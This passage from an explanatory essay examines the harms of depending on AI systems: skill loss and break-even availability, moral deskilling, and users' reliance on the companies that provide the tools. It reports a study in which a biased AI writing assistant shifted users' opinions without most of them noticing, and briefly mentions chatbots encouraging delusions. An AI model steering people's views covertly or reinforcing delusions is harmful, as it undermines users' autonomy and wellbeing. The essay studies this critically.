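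Chatbots fit the original conditions badly. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people should check a chatbot, because it can be wrong while sounding confident. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses a chatbot well is consulting it, not extending their mind with it. Otto also decides when to open the notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that drew on Clark's writings, then considered whether those writings counted as part of the chatbot's own extended system. This condition was one difficulty, because a separate program, not the language model, decided when to look things up. An assistant that gives its user unrequested advice differs from Otto's notebook in much the same way.

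Under the condition about trust, the less critically someone uses a chatbot, the stronger the case for calling it part of their mind. But a tool can be part of someone's mind and still serve them badly. Clark and Chalmers describe a "Twin Otto" whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, so he has a false belief and walks to the wrong place. The extended-mind thesis is a good reply to people who treat any drop in unassisted performance as a harm, but it doesn't show that Otto would be fine if he lost the notebook. If anything, the loss sounds worse if the notebook is part of his mind.

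### How often must the system be available?

Whether a loss of skill is worth it depends partly on how often people have to work without the system. Let *u*₀ be their unassisted performance before they adopted it, *u*₁ their unassisted performance afterwards, *a* their performance with it, and *p* the share of cases in which it is available. Their average performance after adoption is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *u*₁

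This is at least as good as the old level, *u*₀, when

*p* ≥ (*u*₀ − *u*₁) / (*a* − *u*₁)

The top of the fraction is the skill they have lost, and the bottom is how much the system now adds to what they can do alone. The formula applies if *a* is higher than *u*₀. Otherwise the system never makes up for the loss.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Whether their reliance on AI is a harm depends on what they achieve with it. Suppose AI adds 8.1 percentage points to their detection rate, about the average gain in the 44 trials that Zhou cites.

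| Assumption about the rate with AI | *a* | AI must be available in at least |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 8.1 points to the old rate | 36.5% | 43% of examinations |
| AI adds 8.1 points to the reduced rate | 30.5% | 74% of examinations |
| The rate the Polish doctors actually had with AI | 25.3% | No share is enough |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has established that AI caused the fall, and the trials took place in other clinics. But the gap between the first two rows is important, because in the first the software fully makes up for whatever skill the doctors have lost, while in the second it adds to their reduced skill. A calculator is like the first case, since it gives the same answer however bad its user is at arithmetic. Detection software is probably closer to the second, because it can't mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into view.

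The formula also assumes that all cases matter equally, although outages may coincide with the ones that matter most. The claims clerk used to judge 80 claims in 100 correctly alone, and now judges 92 correctly with the software and 70 without it. The clerk breaks even if the software is available for about 45% of claims, so 99% seems more than enough. If the software is missing for one claim in 100, the clerk does worse overall than before adoption only if that claim matters at least 119 times as much as an ordinary one. Such a difference is unlikely in an insurance office but plausible in a cockpit, where a mistake usually means a bumpy flight but occasionally causes a crash.

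Undetected errors make the system look better than it is. If six of the clerk's 92 "correct" decisions were undetected errors, *a* would be 86, and the break-even share would rise from 45% to 63%.

Newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with, so *u*₀ is the level they would have reached by learning without AI. Suppose new clerks who learn with the software get only 50 claims in 100 right alone, and only 88 with it because they catch fewer of its mistakes. Their break-even share is 79%. As they replace experienced clerks who retire, the office needs the software to be available more of the time, even though the software hasn't changed. But the Polish trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better alone afterwards than those who learned without it, and if AI was the reason, they had no loss to make up for.

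The formula compares dependence with never having had the system, but employers could also adopt the system and make people practise without it. Suppose the clerk handles one claim in 20 without the software, and this is enough to keep unassisted performance at 80. In every 100 claims, practice loses 0.6 of a correct decision, because the clerk handles five claims without help that would have added 12 points each. It gains ten points on the one claim that arrives during an outage, or 0.1 of a correct decision. Practice is therefore worthwhile if that claim matters more than six times as much as an ordinary one. If it matters between six and 119 times as much, the software improves the office's work even without practice, but a manager would still be wrong not to schedule any.

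People can sometimes keep their skills without giving up any of the AI's help. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023) in which a radiologist and an AI system examined the same scans separately, and either could flag a patient for further tests. Together they detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists. The radiologist had no contact with the AI, and so did the whole task as before.

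### Values that change unnoticed

The break-even formula covers only the practical worry about dependence, that people will do badly when the system isn't there. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes this from the worry about losing skills that are valuable for their own sake or form part of a good life. In its example, an AI does all of someone's reasoning about what to aim for in life. That person would be no better off for it, even if the AI never failed.

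Buijsman and colleagues draw a related distinction between two parts of autonomy: *competence*, such as the ability to plan, and *authenticity*, which means that a person's decisions reflect values that are really their own. They think a programmer who loses some ability to write code alone may have lost nothing important if the programmer and the AI write better code together. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious.

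In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI writing assistant that leaned towards one side were more likely to argue for that side, and more likely to give it as their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted that view. The assistant could have had this effect even if the posts it wrote were excellent.

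A person can usually find out that they have lost a skill by trying the task, and can often get it back with practice. Someone whose values have shifted has no such test, and will judge the new values by the standards they now hold. Buijsman and colleagues point out that even someone who notices the shift may struggle to work out which of their competing values were originally theirs.

But people have always picked up values from parents, friends and newspapers without noticing, and nobody regards all of those values as inauthentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a person should at least be able to become aware that their values have changed, but they acknowledge that philosophers don't agree on what makes a value authentic. An opinion about social media is hardly a deep value, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

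This objection refutes the idea that every unnoticed influence is a harm. It is less convincing when applied to a system that millions of people use, because parents and newspapers disagree with one another, while a single model may push all its users the same way. Buijsman and colleagues cite research suggesting that ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms, so people elsewhere may have more to lose. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding the right kind of friction to choices, similar to the pauses that Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents.

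### Moral deskilling

Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) extends the idea of deskilling from factory work to ethics. Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines *moral deskilling* as the loss of skill at making moral decisions.

A head teacher might let an AI system recommend which pupils to exclude, and its recommendations might be fairer than the head's own. The pupils would benefit, but the head would get less practice at hearing out an angry parent, noticing that a sullen boy is frightened, or deciding when a rule should bend. The head also needs these abilities in the staffroom and at home, where there is no software to help. Losing the ability to use a slide rule matters less, because few people need one at home.

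*AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) centers on the difference between losing a particular skill and losing a basic human capacity. Losing a skill such as basket-weaving or coding may be harmless, because it can free people to learn something else. Losing the capacities to know, to create, to form relationships and to use willpower is always a reason for worry, because exercising them is part of living well. A helicopter could put someone on the summit of Everest, but most of the value of being there comes from the climb. Ferdman also thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals to resist this loss alone, since people develop these capacities from others and in surroundings that call for them.

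The best objection is that delegating some moral decisions could leave people with more time for harder ones. *TWCF Project Description*, an outline of research at the Australian National University, suggests that automation could free people for the most morally demanding parts of their relationships. The head teacher might spend the hours saved with the pupils most likely to be excluded. AI could also give people practice at making moral decisions. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes a proposed AI adviser that would question its users as Socrates might have, instead of telling them what to do.

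Vallor accepts that technology could improve moral skills as well as weaken them. But *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, another paper by Vallor, warns that technical, political and economic conditions could disrupt the historical pattern of new kinds of expertise replacing old ones. If AI saves a head teacher five hours a week, the school authority may give the head a second school to run rather than time to develop new skills.

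People may also hand over the same task to AI first every time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) finds no sure way to prevent this, because the system that saves a decision-maker the most effort is often the one they should use first. It suggests that people who reflect on how their abilities are changing might at least notice the loss of those abilities.

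Moral deskilling is plausible, but so far there is little direct evidence for it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most work on the subject is conceptual. Researchers could test the idea by giving head teachers invented cases to judge before and after a year of using such software, though they would first have to agree on what counts as judging well.

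### Depending on a provider's goodwill

A person can keep every skill and value and still be in a weak position if somebody else controls the tool they depend on. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time. Pettit calls this *domination*, where one party has the power to interfere in another's choices and nothing forces it to consider the other's interests.

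A company that runs an AI system may have some of this power over people who depend on the system. It can raise the price, change what the system will discuss, or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. On Pettit's view, the problem begins before the company does any of this. A small firm that can't operate without the system may get excellent service for ten years, but it has to stay on good terms with its supplier throughout.

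To the objection that someone might take away Otto's notebook, Clark and Chalmers replied that a surgeon might equally tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't show that either of them lacks the belief. That reply works for belief but not for freedom. A surgeon who operated on Inga without her consent could go to prison, but if Otto's notes were in a company's app, the company could probably change the app overnight without breaking its contract with him.

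Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this to restrictions on AI systems. It argues that even if a system only supports someone's thinking, disrupting it needs a justification in proportion to what the person loses. It adds that the user often has evidence the company lacks about whether their use is a help or a harmful dependency. This is a useful warning to companies that restrict a system for its users' own good, but the user's judgment can't always settle the matter, because someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is badly placed to judge whether the chatbot is helping.

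Other philosophers reject the idea that power alone makes people unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. A company that wants to keep its customers has good reason not to abuse them. And when a bakery closes, people don't usually think it was dominating its customers.

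The bakery comparison is fair, but it depends on customers being able to switch bakeries easily. A provider's power depends largely on how hard it is for customers to leave. If the small firm could move its records to a competitor in an afternoon, or run a downloaded model on its own computers, it would have little to fear. If moving would take a year and nobody on the staff could do the work by hand in the meantime, the firm would have to accept almost any terms. A law requiring long notice of changes, or giving customers the right to take their data with them, would reduce this power without making the staff any more skilled.

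### Questions to ask of any case

These arguments suggest five questions about any system that people have come to depend on:

1. How often will they have to manage without it, and will those occasions matter more than usual?
2. Can anyone tell when it is wrong?
3. If they wanted to do the task themselves again, could they, and how long would it take?
4. Who can change or withdraw the system, and what could its users do about it?
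5. Would they have a reason to do the task themselves even if the system did it perfectly?

The second question doesn't require every user to be an expert. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that delegation needs "a usable chain of understanding", but not that every patient or worker must be able to reproduce the AI's work. A patient need not know how to read a scan if a doctor involved can explain and correct the result. The paper also accepts that protecting skills can turn into a defence of old routines, and many people would gladly give up some routines, such as filling in expenses forms. That is a good reason to ask the fifth question honestly.

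The answers may also differ between people who use the same system. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* notes that AI may make the people who design and supervise a service more capable, while making those who only receive the result less capable. A council's staff may be able to check and reverse a housing decision that the tenant can't read. Asking the questions only of the staff would make the arrangement look much safer than it is for the tenant.

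No one can add up the answers to get a score, either. Suppose a woman retires to a village in Portugal and uses a translation app instead of learning Portuguese. The app works well, and her phone is nearly always charged. But she may need Portuguese most in an ambulance, when she can't hold the phone. She can't tell when the app has mistranslated her doctor, though a bilingual neighbour could check anything important. She could still learn the language, but it will be harder at 80 than at 65. The company that owns the app has little power over her, because she could switch to another within minutes if it closed this one.

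Her answer to the last question probably matters most. If she only wants to buy groceries and pay her bills, the app and a plan for emergencies may be all she needs. If she moved there to make friends, she may find that people don't linger to talk through a phone, however good the translation is. A tourist who spends a week in the same village depends on the app just as completely but loses almost nothing.
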